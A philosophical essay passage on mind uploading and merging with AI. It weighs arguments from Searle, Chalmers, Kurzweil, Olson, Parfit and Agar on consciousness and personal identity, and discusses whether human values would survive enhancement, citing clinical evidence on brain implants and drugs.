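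The most famous argument on the other side is John Searle's Chinese Room, which Agar (2011) retells in *Ray Kurzweil and Uploading*. Searle imagines himself in a locked room while people outside pass in slips of paper covered with squiggles. An enormous English rule book lists which squiggles to write in reply. The squiggles are Chinese, and his answers are as good as a native speaker's, yet he understands none of them. Searle concludes that a computer, which also manipulates symbols by rule, understands nothing.

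KurzweilAI's *Gelernter, Kurzweil debate machine consciousness* (2006) is the transcript of an MIT debate in which the computer scientist David Gelernter gave a similar argument. He said that a person could carry out any program's instructions by hand, and he saw no reason why doing so should create a new consciousness. Kurzweil replied that the program would have to match a brain with 100 trillion connections all working at once, which is nothing like the software of the time. He added that the same argument would wrongly imply that brains aren't conscious, since each neuron only shuffles chemicals and has no more understanding than a rule book.

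The second reply is better. Gelernter pointed out that a single ordinary computer could simulate any number of parallel processors, so parallelism adds only speed. But if mindless parts can add up to a mind in one case, their mindlessness doesn't rule it out in another. This leaves open whether silicon parts would do. Gelernter compared the question to the search for a cheap substitute for ultramarine, a blue pigment once made only from a rare stone. Chemists eventually made one, but nobody was entitled to assume beforehand that they would. Kurzweil doesn't claim certainty either. He said in the debate that his acceptance of machines that seem conscious is "a philosophical and not a scientific position". He had already conceded in *One Half of an Argument* (2001) that no instrument could detect subjective experience without philosophical assumptions built into it.

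Chalmers offers an argument where Kurzweil offers a conviction. It starts from the gradual replacement of neurons and runs like this:

1. Suppose an artificial part can duplicate exactly how any neuron responds to its inputs. (If neurons do something that no computer can simulate, the argument fails here.)
2. Then a person whose neurons surgeons replace one by one will behave the same at every stage, and will go on saying that he or she is conscious.
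3. During the process consciousness must vanish suddenly, fade gradually or stay.
4. It is unlikely to vanish suddenly. If one replacement seemed to switch it off, the surgeons could divide that part into ten and replace the pieces in turn. Repeating this either turns the sudden loss into a gradual one or leaves a single neuron, or something smaller, as the difference between full experience and none.
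5. It is unlikely to fade. Halfway through, the person might see but no longer hear, or see only in black and white, while functioning normally and believing that nothing had changed. A conscious being would be deeply out of touch with its own experience.
6. So consciousness most plausibly stays throughout, and the finished upload has it.

Most of the doubt concerns step 5. Agar compares gradual replacement to Alzheimer's disease, in which patients tend to notice what they have lost only when they fail at something they used to do easily. A person with perfect artificial parts would never fail in this way, so their mind could shrink without their noticing. Chalmers finds this hard to take seriously. But the brain is what notices changes and forms beliefs about them, and the artificial parts would by assumption do both exactly as before. The person would therefore believe that nothing had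 changed whether or not anything had, so the belief is poor evidence.

The same difficulty affects an experiment proposed by Schneider, who takes a wait-and-see attitude to machine consciousness. She suggests learning from patients who receive chips in brain areas that underlie experience. If they notice no deficit, she argues, we would have reason to think that the chip's material can support consciousness. A reported loss would be a reason to distrust the chip, but a report of no loss would be much weaker evidence in its favor, because a chip that duplicated everything the old neurons did would also duplicate the report, whether or not it supported consciousness.

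The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci, who answered Chalmers in the same collection of essays, thinks consciousness is a biological process like photosynthesis. A computer can simulate photosynthesis in every detail without making any sugar. Chalmers accepts that many things are like this, and points out that a simulated rainstorm isn't wet. But simulating some other things does reproduce them, as when a simulated computer really computes. The two philosophers disagree about which group consciousness belongs to. The argument from gradual replacement is a fairly good reason to think consciousness is like computing, but it depends on a judgement about what is hard to believe in cases no one has experienced.

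This worry is less acute for brain interfaces than for uploading. An implant that only adds to the brain leaves the biological neurons working, so the person would presumably remain conscious even if Searle is right. The added part, however, might not be conscious. Most of the capacity of Kurzweil's enlarged mind would be in the cloud, and if the neurons there produced no consciousness, that mind would be a small conscious region attached to a large unconscious machine.

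### Kurzweil's pattern

Even if uploads would be conscious, it doesn't follow that anyone survives by becoming one. Kurzweil thinks a person could, because he accepts patternism, the view that a person is a pattern of information and survives wherever the pattern continues. He argues for this view on the grounds that bodies constantly exchange their matter with their surroundings. In a passage that Olson quotes in *The Central Dogma Of Transhumanism*, Kurzweil compares a person to the pattern that water makes as it rushes past rocks in a stream, which lasts even though the water is always changing.

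Kurzweil tests this view in his 2005 book with two thought experiments. In the first, somebody scans him while he sleeps and builds an exact copy, which has his memories and would sincerely claim to be him. But the original Kurzweil is still in bed, and he would object if told in the morning that nobody needed his old body any more. He grants that the copy is someone else. In the second, surgeons replace a small part of his brain with an artificial equivalent. He is obviously still himself afterwards, like the patients who already have implants for deafness or Parkinson's disease. The surgeons then replace one part after another until nothing biological remains. On the view he favours, he is still the same person.

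These verdicts are hard to reconcile. At the moment of copying, the copy has exactly Kurzweil's pattern, so if he were simply that pattern, the copy would be him. He says it isn't, so something besides the pattern must matter, most obviously continuity, an unbroken path from the old system to the new one. But if continuity is required, patternism as he usually states it is false, and scanning and destroying a brain would kill the person, however perfect the copy. Gradual replacement and copying followed by destruction could also end with the same machine in the same state, so a person's survival would depend entirely on how the machine reached that state. Kurzweil noticed this problem and did not claim in 2005 to have resolved it.

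A patternist can repair the view by requiring both the right pattern and the right kind of continuity, but it is hard to say which kind that is and why it should matter so much. Cause and effect alone can't be enough, since the sleeping Kurzweil's brain also causes the copy to be as it is, through the scan. Kurzweil also writes in his 2001 essay that the part of the universe he considers to be himself is "not at all clear cut", because people identify only weakly with their toes and sometimes include the people they love. That may well be true, but it makes "us" a vague word to base a claim about safety on.

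### Chalmers's arguments for and against survival

The argument about consciousness cannot settle the question of identity. Chalmers explains why by imagining a twin identical to him molecule for molecule. The twin would have the same kind of experiences, but if someone killed Chalmers and spared the twin, Chalmers would be dead, because the two are separate beings even though they are exactly alike.

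His argument against survival begins with an upload that leaves the original unharmed. Yesterday technicians scanned Dave and started a digital copy. Today there are two conscious beings, whom Chalmers calls BioDave and DigiDave. Most people would say that BioDave is Dave, and that he keeps Dave's house and friends. The argument then runs:

1. When the original survives the scan, DigiDave is not Dave.
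2. If DigiDave is not Dave in that case, he is not Dave when the scan destroys the original either.
3. So when the scan destroys the original, DigiDave is not Dave, and Dave is dead.

One reply is that a person survives as whichever later being is most closely related to him. DigiDave would then be Dave only if BioDave is gone. Some philosophers accept this, but it makes Dave's survival depend on what happens to somebody else. Another reply is that DigiDave is Dave even while BioDave exists. Since BioDave has at least as good a claim to be Dave, it seems to follow that the two are one person, even though one may be eating lunch while the other is running on a server. Chalmers thinks the optimist's best option is to compare the case to a person splitting in two, which leads to Parfit's view of survival.

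The argument for survival uses a thought experiment about slow replacement. Each month, surgeons replace 1 percent of Dave's brain with a circuit that does the same job, so after 100 months none of the original brain is left. Dave₀ refers to Dave at the start, and Daveₙ refers to the person after n months.

1. Each month's replacement leaves the same person, so Daveₙ₊₁ is Daveₙ.
2. If that is true at every step, Dave₁₀₀ is Dave₀.
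3. So Dave₁₀₀ is Dave.

The conclusion follows from the monthly claim because identity is transitive, meaning that if a is b and b is c, then a is c. Someone who rejects the conclusion therefore has to reject the monthly claim. But if replacing 1 percent could end a person's existence, we can ask whether replacing a tenth of that could too, and so on down to one neuron. It is hard to believe that losing a particular neuron could kill someone, especially since neurons die every day.

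A critic might answer that survival comes in degrees, so Dave slowly dies over the 100 months, just as a heap of sand eventually disappears even though removing one grain never seems to make it stop being a heap. Chalmers replies that the ordinary turnover of matter in the brain would then be slowly killing all of us too. He also describes a version in which Dave stays awake throughout. Replacing a few neurons doesn't interrupt Dave's stream of consciousness from one moment to the next, so a single stream runs from beginning to end. Chalmers considers this an extremely strong reason to say that Dave remains the same person.

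If a person can survive this process over years, it is hard to see why they would not survive it over hours, minutes or seconds. At the extreme, the process becomes the instant destruction and copying of the whole brain, which is death according to the argument about BioDave. The two arguments cannot both be sound. Chalmers thinks the pessimist's best reply is that the intermediate stages matter because each one passes identity on to the next. People say something similar about a ship whose crew replaces its planks over the years: it stays the same ship, while a duplicate built from scratch would be a new one.

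Chalmers leans towards optimism that a person would survive uploading, but he would hesitate before a scan that destroyed his brain. He is reasonably confident that a person would survive gradual replacement of the brain. Philosophers are also divided. He cites a 2009 survey of 931 philosophers, in which 34 percent favoured a psychological account of identity, such as one based on continuing memory and character, and 17 percent favoured a biological one. The survey had no question about uploading, but it had one about a teleporter that destroys the traveller and builds a duplicate from new matter. On that question, 38 percent leaned towards calling the result survival and 31 percent towards calling it death.

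Schneider, writing in the Financial Times, uses a story by the science fiction writer Greg Egan to argue that replacing a person's brain with a computer would probably kill them. Everyone in the story has a small computer in their head, called the jewel, which spends years learning to imitate the brain. Once the imitation is good enough, surgeons remove the brain and the jewel takes over. Something goes wrong in Egan's story, but Schneider asks us to suppose that the jewel works perfectly. The brain and the jewel have existed side by side for years, and during that time the person was surely the brain. She finds it implausible that the person's consciousness would move to the jewel when the surgeons remove the brain, and thinks it more likely that the person dies on the operating table.

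This argument is persuasive about the jewel because it is a second complete mind in the same head, as DigiDave is on a server. Schneider applies the lesson more widely, to people who augment themselves with chips. In a line that Futurism quotes, she writes that "there will be a point at which you end your life". The story gives less support for that, because someone who replaces neurons one at a time never has two complete minds, and a chip that adds an ability doesn't imitate anything the brain already does. She may be right that enough additions would end the original person, but she needs a separate argument for it.

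### People as organisms

Olson thinks both sides in this dispute start from the wrong account of what people are. He begins with puzzles like Chalmers's. If technicians can upload a person once, they can upload the same person into two computers. Each upload would have an equal claim to be the original, but they cannot both be, since one thing cannot be two things. Philosophers often respond that a person survives only if there is just one successor. Taken strictly, that rule implies that an otherwise harmless scan would be fatal if someone used it to start a copy, because there would then be two successors. Under this rule, if Martians scanned Olson and started a copy while he was in the middle of a sentence, he would cease to exist without anyone noticing.

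He adds a puzzle about duplicates, in which the British Wittgenstein Society has a scan of Wittgenstein's brain and wants to question a replica about his work, to spare Wittgenstein himself the ordeal. The Austrian society has the same scan and wants to bring Wittgenstein himself back, to attract visitors. Apparently the Austrians should do nothing differently, since both societies would load the same information into the same sort of computer. If uploading moved a person into a computer, there would be no difference between reviving Wittgenstein and making a new person just like him.

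Olson regards these puzzles as symptoms of a deeper problem. They apply equally to teleporters, and gradual uploading mostly avoids them. The deeper problem, he thinks, is that people are material things, and moving a material thing requires moving some of its matter. A living body can replace all of its atoms over time, but not all at once. Nobody could send a person by telegraph, just as nobody can send a dog that way. More specifically, people appear to be animals. They were once embryos, which is not true of any computer. A scan may leave the animal unharmed or kill it, but either way the animal stays behind.

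He objects most strongly to the claim that a person is a pattern. All copies of *Moby-Dick* share one pattern of words, and a pattern in that sense never changes or does anything, whereas people fall asleep and wake up. A person could be a thing that has a certain pattern, but every object has a pattern, and this doesn't explain how a person could get into a computer. The objection works against what Kurzweil literally wrote, but it is weaker against the more careful view that a person lasts as long as there is psychological continuity, meaning overlapping chains of memory, character and intention.

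Schneider and Joseph Corabi reached a similar conclusion with a different argument in a commentary on Chalmers's original article. As Olson summarises their argument, uploading would leave a gap in a person's existence, and material things cannot have such gaps. Olson agrees that people cannot upload themselves but says he cannot follow the reasoning about gaps. He suspects that if gaps are impossible, it is because a material thing must always help cause its own continued existence.

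Gradual replacement is harder for Olson to dismiss because some of the old matter is present at each stage. He doubts anyone believes that gradual uploading is possible but sudden uploading is impossible. Chalmers doesn't believe this and is only more confident about gradual uploading. But Kurzweil's two verdicts seem to commit him to a similar view.

Olson's view that people are animals also has an odd consequence for merging in the looser sense. An animal with an artificial hip is still the same animal, so presumably an animal with a brain implant is too. On this view, a person with a cloud extension clearly survives. But the artificial neurons on a remote computer would hardly be part of the animal, so the person would remain an unenhanced human connected to something else, and the machine's intelligence would not become their own. A person could both survive and gain that intelligence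 only if people are the sort of thing that can grow beyond the organism.

### Parfit's reply

The English philosopher Derek Parfit argued that identity matters much less than people think. Chalmers acknowledges that his own discussion follows Parfit's closely. In Parfit's central case, surgeons divide a person's brain and place each half in a new body, where it works well. Two people wake up with the original's memories and character, and because there are two of them, they can't both be identical to the original. Yet each is related to the original in the way people ordinarily hope to be related to their future selves, and it would be strange to regard the outcome as death just because both transplants succeeded. Parfit concluded that this psychological relation, which he called relation R, is what matters. Unlike identity, it can hold between one person and two successors.

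If that is right, Dave need not worry about which successor is really him, because both have what he cares about in surviving. A supporter of uploading could then give up the claim that uploads are the same people and say instead that uploading is as good as survival.

Olson tests this reply by imagining that kidnappers will scan him harmlessly, start a computer person who is psychologically just like him, and then torture whichever of the two he chooses. If uploading preserved what matters, a completely selfish Olson should not care which one they torture, but he says he would much rather it was the computer person. Most readers will probably share this reaction. But Parfit was asking people to revise reactions like it, and Olson concedes that he may be wrong about where his interests lie.

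Parfit's reply suits uploading better than merging. A faithful upload has all of the original's memories and aims, so the psychological connection between them is as strong as it could be. But this connection comes in degrees, and enhancement can weaken it. Someone who became thousands of times more capable, and whose human years made up a tiny share of their memories and concerns, might retain only a faint connection with the person who first agreed to the implant.

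Chalmers's argument for gradual replacement has the same limitation. Each step seems harmless because the artificial parts do exactly what the old neurons did, but merging is meant to make the parts do more. Chalmers briefly considers this and says that if surgeons overhaul a mind one component at a time, with reasonable psychological continuity between each stage and the next, it is reasonable to think the original person survives. He may be right, since children also become very different adults through gradual, continuous change.

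A supporter of merging cannot rely on gradualness alone, though, because many small changes can add up to a different person. Parfit imagined a range of cases in which scientists replace more and more of his cells with cells modelled on Greta Garbo's. At one end he is nearly unchanged, and at the other there is a woman who resembles Garbo and has none of his memories. Each case differs only slightly from the next, but it would be absurd to conclude that Parfit survives at the far end. The enlarged mind also has to keep enough of what the original person was. Some patients with brain implants have reported changes of character, even though their devices do far less than Kurzweil's would.

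### Agar's wager

People may have to decide whether to upload before philosophers settle these questions. Agar argues that the uncertainty alone is a reason to refuse. He calls the argument Searle's Wager, after Pascal's argument that anyone unsure about God should bet on God's existence. If uploading works, the person gets a longer life and a vastly better mind. If Searle is right that computers cannot think consciously, the person dies and a machine takes over. Someone who refuses stays alive either way, and can still have enhancements that leave the biological brain in place. Agar applies the argument to gradual replacement as well as to a single scan. In the gradual case, he says the upload happens when a person's psychology comes to depend mainly on electronic circuits rather than neurons.

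The argument depends on how good the alternative is. Let S be the value of staying biological, U the value of a successful upload and p the probability that uploading succeeds. If failure is worth nothing, the expected value of uploading is p × U, so uploading is better only when p is greater than S/U. The numbers in this table are invented to show how much the answer can vary.

| Person deciding | Value of staying | Value of a successful upload | Success must be more likely than |
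|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy, with good biological enhancements | 90 | 100 | 90% |
| Dying, with no treatment left | 1 | 100 | 1% |
| Healthy, but values an uploaded life very highly | 90 | 1,000 | 9% |

Agar has in mind someone like the person in the first row. He expects medicine to extend healthy lives enormously before uploading becomes possible, because uploading would require a completed neuroscience and more. He suggests someone might be 80 percent sure that computers can think, which is enough to defend the view confidently in a seminar. With the invented values, uploading has an expected value of 80 for that person, compared with 90 for staying. Agar accepts that a dying patient could rationally take the risk.

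His argument also requires the extra benefits of uploading to be modest, and he argues that they would be modest to the people choosing. Most people would prefer a one-in-ten chance of $1 million to a one-in-a-thousand chance of $100 million, although both are worth $100,000 on average, because the first million buys most of what they want. Similarly, better health, a longer life and fluency in foreign languages would satisfy most of people's current desires. Few people now want anything that only a mind the size of a galaxy could provide.

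Levy (2011), in *Searle's Wager*, objects to Agar's claim that the wager requires only a probability above zero that Searle is right. Levy answers that a rule against every action that might cause death would forbid too much to guide anyone. *Is mind-uploading existentially risky?* (2014), a blog series on the dispute, goes through his examples. Crossing the road carries some risk of death, and so do the partial brain implants that Agar seems happy to allow, since replacing even part of the brain might end consciousness. Levy also thinks uploading is less likely to mean death than Agar supposes.

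According to the part of the series on IEET's site, Levy also objects that Agar judges the benefits of uploading by the desires of people today, but the risks by the prospects of future people who no longer need to die of disease. A million dollars means a great deal to most people and little to someone who already has many millions. People who had enjoyed biological enhancements for centuries might be bored with them and value an uploaded life far more highly. That would put them in the third row of the table, where a 10 percent chance is good enough.

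In his reply, which the blog series also describes, Agar conceded the first point, that the probabilities matter and a bare possibility of death is not enough. But he argued that the risk is substantial, because people should take seriously the chance that they are wrong when informed opponents with the same evidence disagree. Agar is a committed physicalist, someone who thinks everything is physical, but he would not accept a bet that paid him a small sum if physicalism were true and killed him if it were false. The blogger objects that this bet merely restates the wager, which seems correct. On the benefits, Agar replied that people who gained an intellect on Kurzweil's scale might lose much of their individuality and acquire values that today's humans would find alien.

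Agar has the stronger argument about probability, at least for a healthy person. The 2009 survey found philosophers close to evenly split on whether a person survives teleportation, and anyone who gives their disagreement much weight will find it hard to be 90 percent sure of surviving an upload. Success also requires the upload to be both conscious and the same person. Someone who gives each an independent 80 percent chance should give both together only a 64 percent chance.

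However, the main supporters of merging, such as Musk and Altman, expect people who stay as they are to lose out to machines, perhaps disastrously. If they are right, staying may be worth far less than 90, and everyone is closer to the position of the dying patient. If staying is worth 10 and a successful upload is worth 100, a chance of success above 10 percent would justify the attempt. The wager alone therefore cannot refute their case, but it shows how much they need the claims that unmerged humans are in serious trouble and that merged ones would not be.

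### Whether humanity would survive

A society that decided to upload everyone would face the same uncertainty with much higher stakes. If Searle is right, uploading kills the person, so uploading everyone would leave nobody alive. Schneider considers the possibility that conscious species elsewhere in the universe have given way to machines incapable of consciousness.

Observing the first uploads might not settle whether they are conscious. Chalmers predicts that people will accept partial uploads as conscious once their own friends and relatives have had the procedure and are behaving normally. Kurzweil said in the 2006 debate that machines will convince people they are conscious and will get angry with anyone who doubts them. Both predictions are believable, but as Agar observes, Searle would expect the same behaviour from machines that feel nothing, so a whole society could become convinced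 for reasons that have little to do with whether the machines are conscious.

Suppose instead that the uploads are conscious. Émile Torres, a philosopher who writes about human extinction, claims they would still be a new species. This is hard to dispute in biological terms, since an upload has no cells, genes or line of descent in the ordinary sense. If everybody uploaded, *Homo sapiens* would be extinct. But Kurzweil, who defines humanity by its drive to extend its boundaries, would say humanity had carried on.

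Whether losing the human species would be bad depends partly on what happens to its members. If uploading preserves persons, the species could disappear without anyone dying, and many people might not mind much. Otherwise, everyone would have died and left very accurate successors. People have always died and left successors, but they have not usually died all at once, and their successors did not need them to die in order to exist.

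### Identity and the outcome of AI

Whether an uploaded being is still the same person may be a matter of life and death for the person considering the upload, but it matters much less to everybody else. Suppose technicians upload a kind and sensible woman, the process kills her, and the resulting being is a different person with her character and concerns. She has lost everything, but other people have no more reason to fear this powerful new being than they would have had to fear her with the same abilities.

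It is just as possible that a man would remain unquestionably the same person after a merger and use his new abilities to dominate everyone else. Hibbard remarks that "we" also build and control nuclear weapons. The people who have done the greatest harm in history were human beings with unbroken personal identities. So even if every upload and every merged human were the original person, Kurzweil could not safely infer from "it will be us" that they would share human values.

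People can also keep their identity while losing what they care about most. Agar suggests that most parents would find the prospect of soon not caring what happens to their children as chilling as the prospect of soon being unable to protect them. A parent who stopped caring would still have survived in the ordinary sense, but that survival would not make the children any safer.

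## Whether human values would survive enhancement

Kurzweil's argument moves from "it will be us" to "it will reflect our values", but someone can remain the same person while their values change. A man who was a fierce nationalist at twenty may be a pacifist at fifty and still be the same person. The argument therefore needs a separate values premise, that the merged being keeps values people today would endorse.

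### Whose values

Humans don't share a single set of values for a merged being to keep. People want incompatible things from governments, religions and neighbours, and a few want to kill as many strangers as they can. Kurzweil partly concedes this in the 2005 book. A few pages after the sentence about "us", he writes that the main strategy against dangerous AI should be to foster liberty, tolerance and respect for knowledge and diversity in society now, so that the machines built there will reflect them. "If this sounds vague, it is," he adds, acknowledging that people don't seem to agree on what their values should be. He expects purely nonbiological intelligence to take over eventually and hopes that human values will remain influential after that, which is a much weaker claim than the one he makes about "us".

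Human values might also survive enhancement but do more harm as differences in intelligence grow. Hibbard expects that people who enhance themselves without regulation will keep all their competitive instincts, while the gaps in intelligence between them grow wider than the present gap between people and their pets. He thinks such a society would respect people according to their intelligence, much as humans now respect each other more than they respect a dog. This wouldn't require anyone's character to change, because people already look down on those they consider stupid.

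### Augmentation

Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* lists several methods for shaping a superintelligence's goals. One is augmentation, which means starting with a mind whose motives are already acceptable and raising its intelligence. The obvious candidates are humans, who could be augmented through biological enhancement, brain interfaces or uploading.

Enhancing humans is attractive because nobody has to write their values down, which is very hard. Philosophical Disquisitions' *Bostrom on Superintelligence (6)* (2014), a blog post on this part of the book, illustrates the difficulty with Isaac Asimov's fictional law that a robot may not let a human come to harm through inaction. A superintelligent robot that took this literally might put everyone into an artificial coma, where they would be safest. Its programmers could add an exception for comas, but they could not foresee every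 other case. A decent person doesn't need the exception because she already knows that protecting people doesn't mean putting them in comas.

Kurzweil worries that an intelligent opponent would find a way around any safeguard. Hibbard replies that it wouldn't if its makers designed it not to want to. Augmentation relies on the same idea, except that the makers look for a mind that already wants the right things.

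Much then depends on whose mind it is. Philosophical Disquisitions remarks that it might be wonderful to make Florence Nightingale superintelligent and a nightmare to do the same with Hitler, and that repeated enhancement may exaggerate the person's original flaws. Most candidates would be much harder to judge than these two. A person's record shows how they behave among equals who can criticise them, sack them or call the police, but it is weaker evidence of what they would do if nobody could.

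Bostrom's other worry is that a person's motives may not survive enhancement. He describes human motivation as a complicated product of evolution that nobody understands well, and says an imperfect emulation might preserve someone's intellect but lose part of their personality. niplav doubts that the brain clearly separates what a person ultimately wants from their plans and habits. If niplav is right, surgeons could not simply leave a person's values alone while improving everything else.

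The main alternative is to give an artificial mind its values from scratch. When Bostrom wrote, he thought an AI with a clean mathematical design might be easier to inspect than an enhanced brain, and that engineers might even be able to prove some things about its conduct. That approach has lost some of its advantage, because the AI systems built since then are mostly large neural networks, which are also hard to inspect. Augmentation has lost some of its advantage too, because developers don't write down every value an AI should have. They train the networks on an enormous amount of human writing and then adjust their behaviour with ratings and examples.

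The remaining argument for augmentation is that a good person's kindness has been tested over decades of dealing with other people. A trained network may behave well only because its trainers rewarded good behaviour in the situations they thought of. However, developers can put a network through thousands of trials and discard the versions that fail. It would be wrong to do that to a person, or to an upload if uploads are conscious.

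The choice between augmentation and designing an AI's motives may depend on which technology arrives first. Bostrom points out that if engineers build superintelligent AI before anyone enhances people that far, augmentation comes too late to give that AI its motives. If enhanced people come first, most of the methods for designing motives are of no use. Augmentation describes an enhanced upload quite well, but not a cloud extension that connects a person to a trained language model, because somebody would still have to align the model.

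### What drugs and electrodes do to people's wants

Nobody has enhanced a person to superintelligence, but doctors have long changed people's brains for other reasons, and some of these treatments change what patients want.

The largest body of evidence comes from Parkinson's disease, which destroys cells that produce dopamine, a chemical neurons use to signal to one another. Dopamine is involved in movement and in the brain's response to rewards. Many patients take dopamine agonists, drugs that imitate dopamine. In *Impulse Control Disorders in Parkinson Disease*, Weintraub and colleagues (2010) interviewed 3,090 treated patients at 46 clinics in the United States and Canada about compulsive gambling, buying, sexual behaviour and binge eating. They found at least one of these problems in 13.6 percent of the patients, including 17.1 percent of those taking an agonist and 6.9 percent of the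 rest.

A survey at one point in time can't show whether the drug or the problem came first. Corvol and colleagues (2018), in *Longitudinal Analysis of Impulse Control Disorders in Parkinson Disease*, followed 411 patients for several years. They estimated that about 52 percent of those who had ever taken an agonist developed an impulse control disorder within five years, compared with about 12 percent of those who never had. The disorders gradually went away after patients stopped the drug. Patients were not assigned to treatments at random, but the recoveries strongly suggest that the drugs played a part. The two studies also measured different things, and far more people develop a disorder at some time in five years than have one on the day of an interview.

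A supporter of merging could reply that an urge is different from a value. A patient who gambles away his savings and hates himself for it still believes that he should look after his family. This distinction is fair and probably covers many of the cases, but it is less reassuring to other people. The patient's family has still lost the money, and other people would have to live with what a superintelligent being did, even if it believed it should have acted differently.

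Deep brain stimulation is closer to merging because it uses an implant. Surgeons place electrodes deep in the brain, and a battery-powered device under the skin sends pulses through them. *A Case of Musical Preference for Johnny Cash Following Deep Brain Stimulation of the Nucleus Accumbens* (Mantione, Figee and Denys, 2014) describes a harmless effect in a man with obsessive-compulsive disorder. He had never been much of a Cash fan, but after the operation he wanted to hear little else. His old tastes came back when the batteries ran down.

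Leentjens and colleagues (2004) report a sadder case in *Manipulation of Mental Competence*. Stimulation allowed a 62-year-old Dutchman with severe Parkinson's disease to move, but it also made him manic, and he ran up serious debts. Medication didn't control the mania. With the device off, he was bedridden but could think clearly. When his doctors asked him in that state what he wanted, he chose to have the device on and live in a psychiatric hospital. He approved of becoming manic because the alternative was worse. His approval was genuine, but it doesn't show that his judgement was sound when he was manic.

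Single cases can't show how common such changes are. In *Subjectively Perceived Personality and Mood Changes Associated with Subthalamic Stimulation in Patients with Parkinson's Disease*, Lewis and colleagues (2015) asked patients and their caregivers whether the patients' personalities had changed after the operation. Six of 27 patients (22 percent) reported a change, compared with 44 percent of caregivers. The caregivers may have been mistaken or worn out, but the patients may also have missed changes in themselves. This would matter a great deal if enhanced people had to report on their own values.

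Some researchers think claims that deep brain stimulation (DBS) changes personality are exaggerated. Gilbert, Viaña and Ineichen (2018) reviewed more than 1,500 articles for *Deflating the "DBS Causes Personality Changes" Bubble* and found that philosophers' discussions of such changes had multiplied while first-hand studies remained scarce. Many of the claims went back to a few case reports. The changes families notice may also have other causes. The disease itself affects mood and thinking, and a patient who suddenly recovers some independence may upset a marriage that had adjusted to his being ill.

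Stimulation can even undo an earlier change. The EARLYSTIM trial randomly assigned 251 patients to stimulation with medication or to medication alone. Lhommée and colleagues (2018) found that over two years, compulsive behaviours of the kind linked to dopamine drugs became less severe in the stimulated group, who could take less of the drugs, and slightly more severe in the other group.

This evidence shows that a treatment aimed at one function can alter motivation while leaving a person's intelligence largely intact, though not that enhancement usually would. Most patients on dopamine agonists in the 2010 survey had none of the disorders it covered, and a well-designed implant might avoid the brain's reward circuits altogether. But these treatments are small interventions compared with the cloud extension, and doctors can reverse them by stopping the drug or switching off the current. Replacing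 someone's neurons over many years couldn't be reversed this way, because the original neurons would be gone.

### Shifts that need no side effects

Even an enhancement with no direct effect on motivation could shift a person's values, because the person would understand more. niplav worries that enhanced humans would not cope with ontological crises, which occur when people learn that the things their aims refer to are not as they thought. For example, a missionary who has spent her life saving souls may come to believe that there are no souls. But niplav also points out that ordinary people go through such crises fairly often, and that most of them seem to remain decent.

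Enhancement would bring stranger cases. An upload who believes strongly in one person, one vote might make a thousand copies of herself for an afternoon's work. She would then have to decide whether the copies get a thousand votes, and whether deleting 999 of them in the evening is murder or more like forgetting an afternoon. Her old values don't settle either question, because they rest on the assumption that each person has one body. Two equally good people could extend those values in opposite directions, and both could say they had not changed their minds about anything.

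Power is another influence, and niplav mentions that augmented humans might become "drunk with power". This could mean a real change of character, but it need not, because much ordinary good behaviour depends on needing other people, who can withdraw their help or hit back. A woman who could manage without anyone might find that she had been patient partly because she had to be. niplav also distinguishes intelligence from wisdom, the habit of asking whether one ought to do what one can do, but isn't sure that wisdom is a separate quality. If it is, an implant could raise one without the other.

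Enhanced people might also change their own values on purpose. In an early online post, *Superintelligences' motivation*, Bostrom (1997) calls a mind "autopotent" if it has complete power over itself and complete knowledge of how it works. There is a good argument that such a mind would leave its main aims alone. A father who cares about his children has a reason to refuse a pill that would make him stop caring, because he can foresee that they would be worse off.

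That argument works best for a mind with one clear aim. People have many conflicting aims, and they often want to be rid of some of them, such as envy or the desire to smoke. Bostrom's *What is transhumanism* includes refining people's emotional experiences, along with improving memory and intellect, among the hopes of the movement for human enhancement. Many supporters therefore want enhancement to change some of what people feel. But a person acting on one desire can use enhancement to weaken another. A widower who wants to get back to work might turn down his grief and realize only later that he has also lost some of what made him a loving husband, if he still cares enough to notice.

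The values most common in a population of uploads could change even if no individual upload's values did. Suppose 999 out of 1,000 uploads and their copies copy themselves once a month, doubling their number, while one ambitious upload and its copies do so twice, quadrupling theirs. The ambitious group doubles relative to the others every month, so it makes up just over half the population after ten months and about 99.9 percent after twenty. These figures are invented and ignore any shortage of computers. Every upload kept its original values, but the typical upload at the end is one that likes making copies of itself. Enhancing only kind people doesn't prevent this, since they also differ in how much they want to multiply.

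### Ten steps

People might naturally expect enhancement to be safe if they go slowly and check at each stage that they still approve. Kurzweil's free market works on much the same principle, since buyers have to accept each small advance.

Suppose a kind nurse named Nora goes through ten enhancements. Before each one she looks at what she would become and agrees to it, and afterwards she is glad she did. Suppose also that we could measure how much weight she gives to a stranger's suffering compared with her own projects, and that it starts at 100. Each enhancement makes her projects more absorbing and lowers that weight by a tenth. Nora would refuse any step that lowered it by more than 15 percent, but she thinks a much better mind is worth losing a tenth, so she accepts every time. The weight ends at 100 × 0.9¹⁰, or about 35, a change that would have horrified her if somebody had offered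 it all at once.

The previous section's argument for surviving gradual replacement relied on identity being transitive. If Nora is the same person after each step, she is the same person after all ten. Approval isn't transitive, so although each Nora approves of the next, the original Nora might not approve of the last.

In this version, her tolerance stays fixed at 15 percent and the losses add up. In a worse version, the enhancements also change the standards she judges by. The fifth Nora may see the original's concern for strangers as sentimental, and so count a further loss as an improvement. Her satisfaction afterwards is poor evidence that the step was good, because the step helped produce that satisfaction.

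A careful Nora would foresee this and might insist on comparing every new version of herself with the first. She could write down what she cares about before she starts, or ask old friends to tell her when she has changed. Either would be better than relying on her own approval. But a later Nora would have to interpret the document and decide whether to keep obeying it, and by then she could probably talk her friends into almost anything. Giving the first Nora a permanent veto, perhaps by keeping an unenhanced copy of her, would avoid that problem. But she would have to judge reasons that she can't follow, and she would veto good changes along with bad ones.

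### When change is for the better

It would be strange to hope that human values never change. If people in 1700 had been able to fix them permanently, slavery might still be legal almost everywhere. Many slave owners would have been appalled by their descendants' views, even though those views were right. A being that kept exactly today's values would presumably keep some terrible mistakes too.

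The AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2015) puts this side of the argument most strongly in *Superintelligence*, an essay on Bostrom's book of that name. He thinks that growing up means becoming interested in fundamentally different things, as well as getting better at pursuing the old ones. A child who kept the same goals for life would never develop, and he expects any mind that keeps growing to change its goals too. Human values are always changing, and he expects them to turn into post-human values roughly as cavemen's values turned into modern ones. He also sees no particular reason to fear that people would grow into superintelligences obsessed with one simple goal, since people are nothing like that now.

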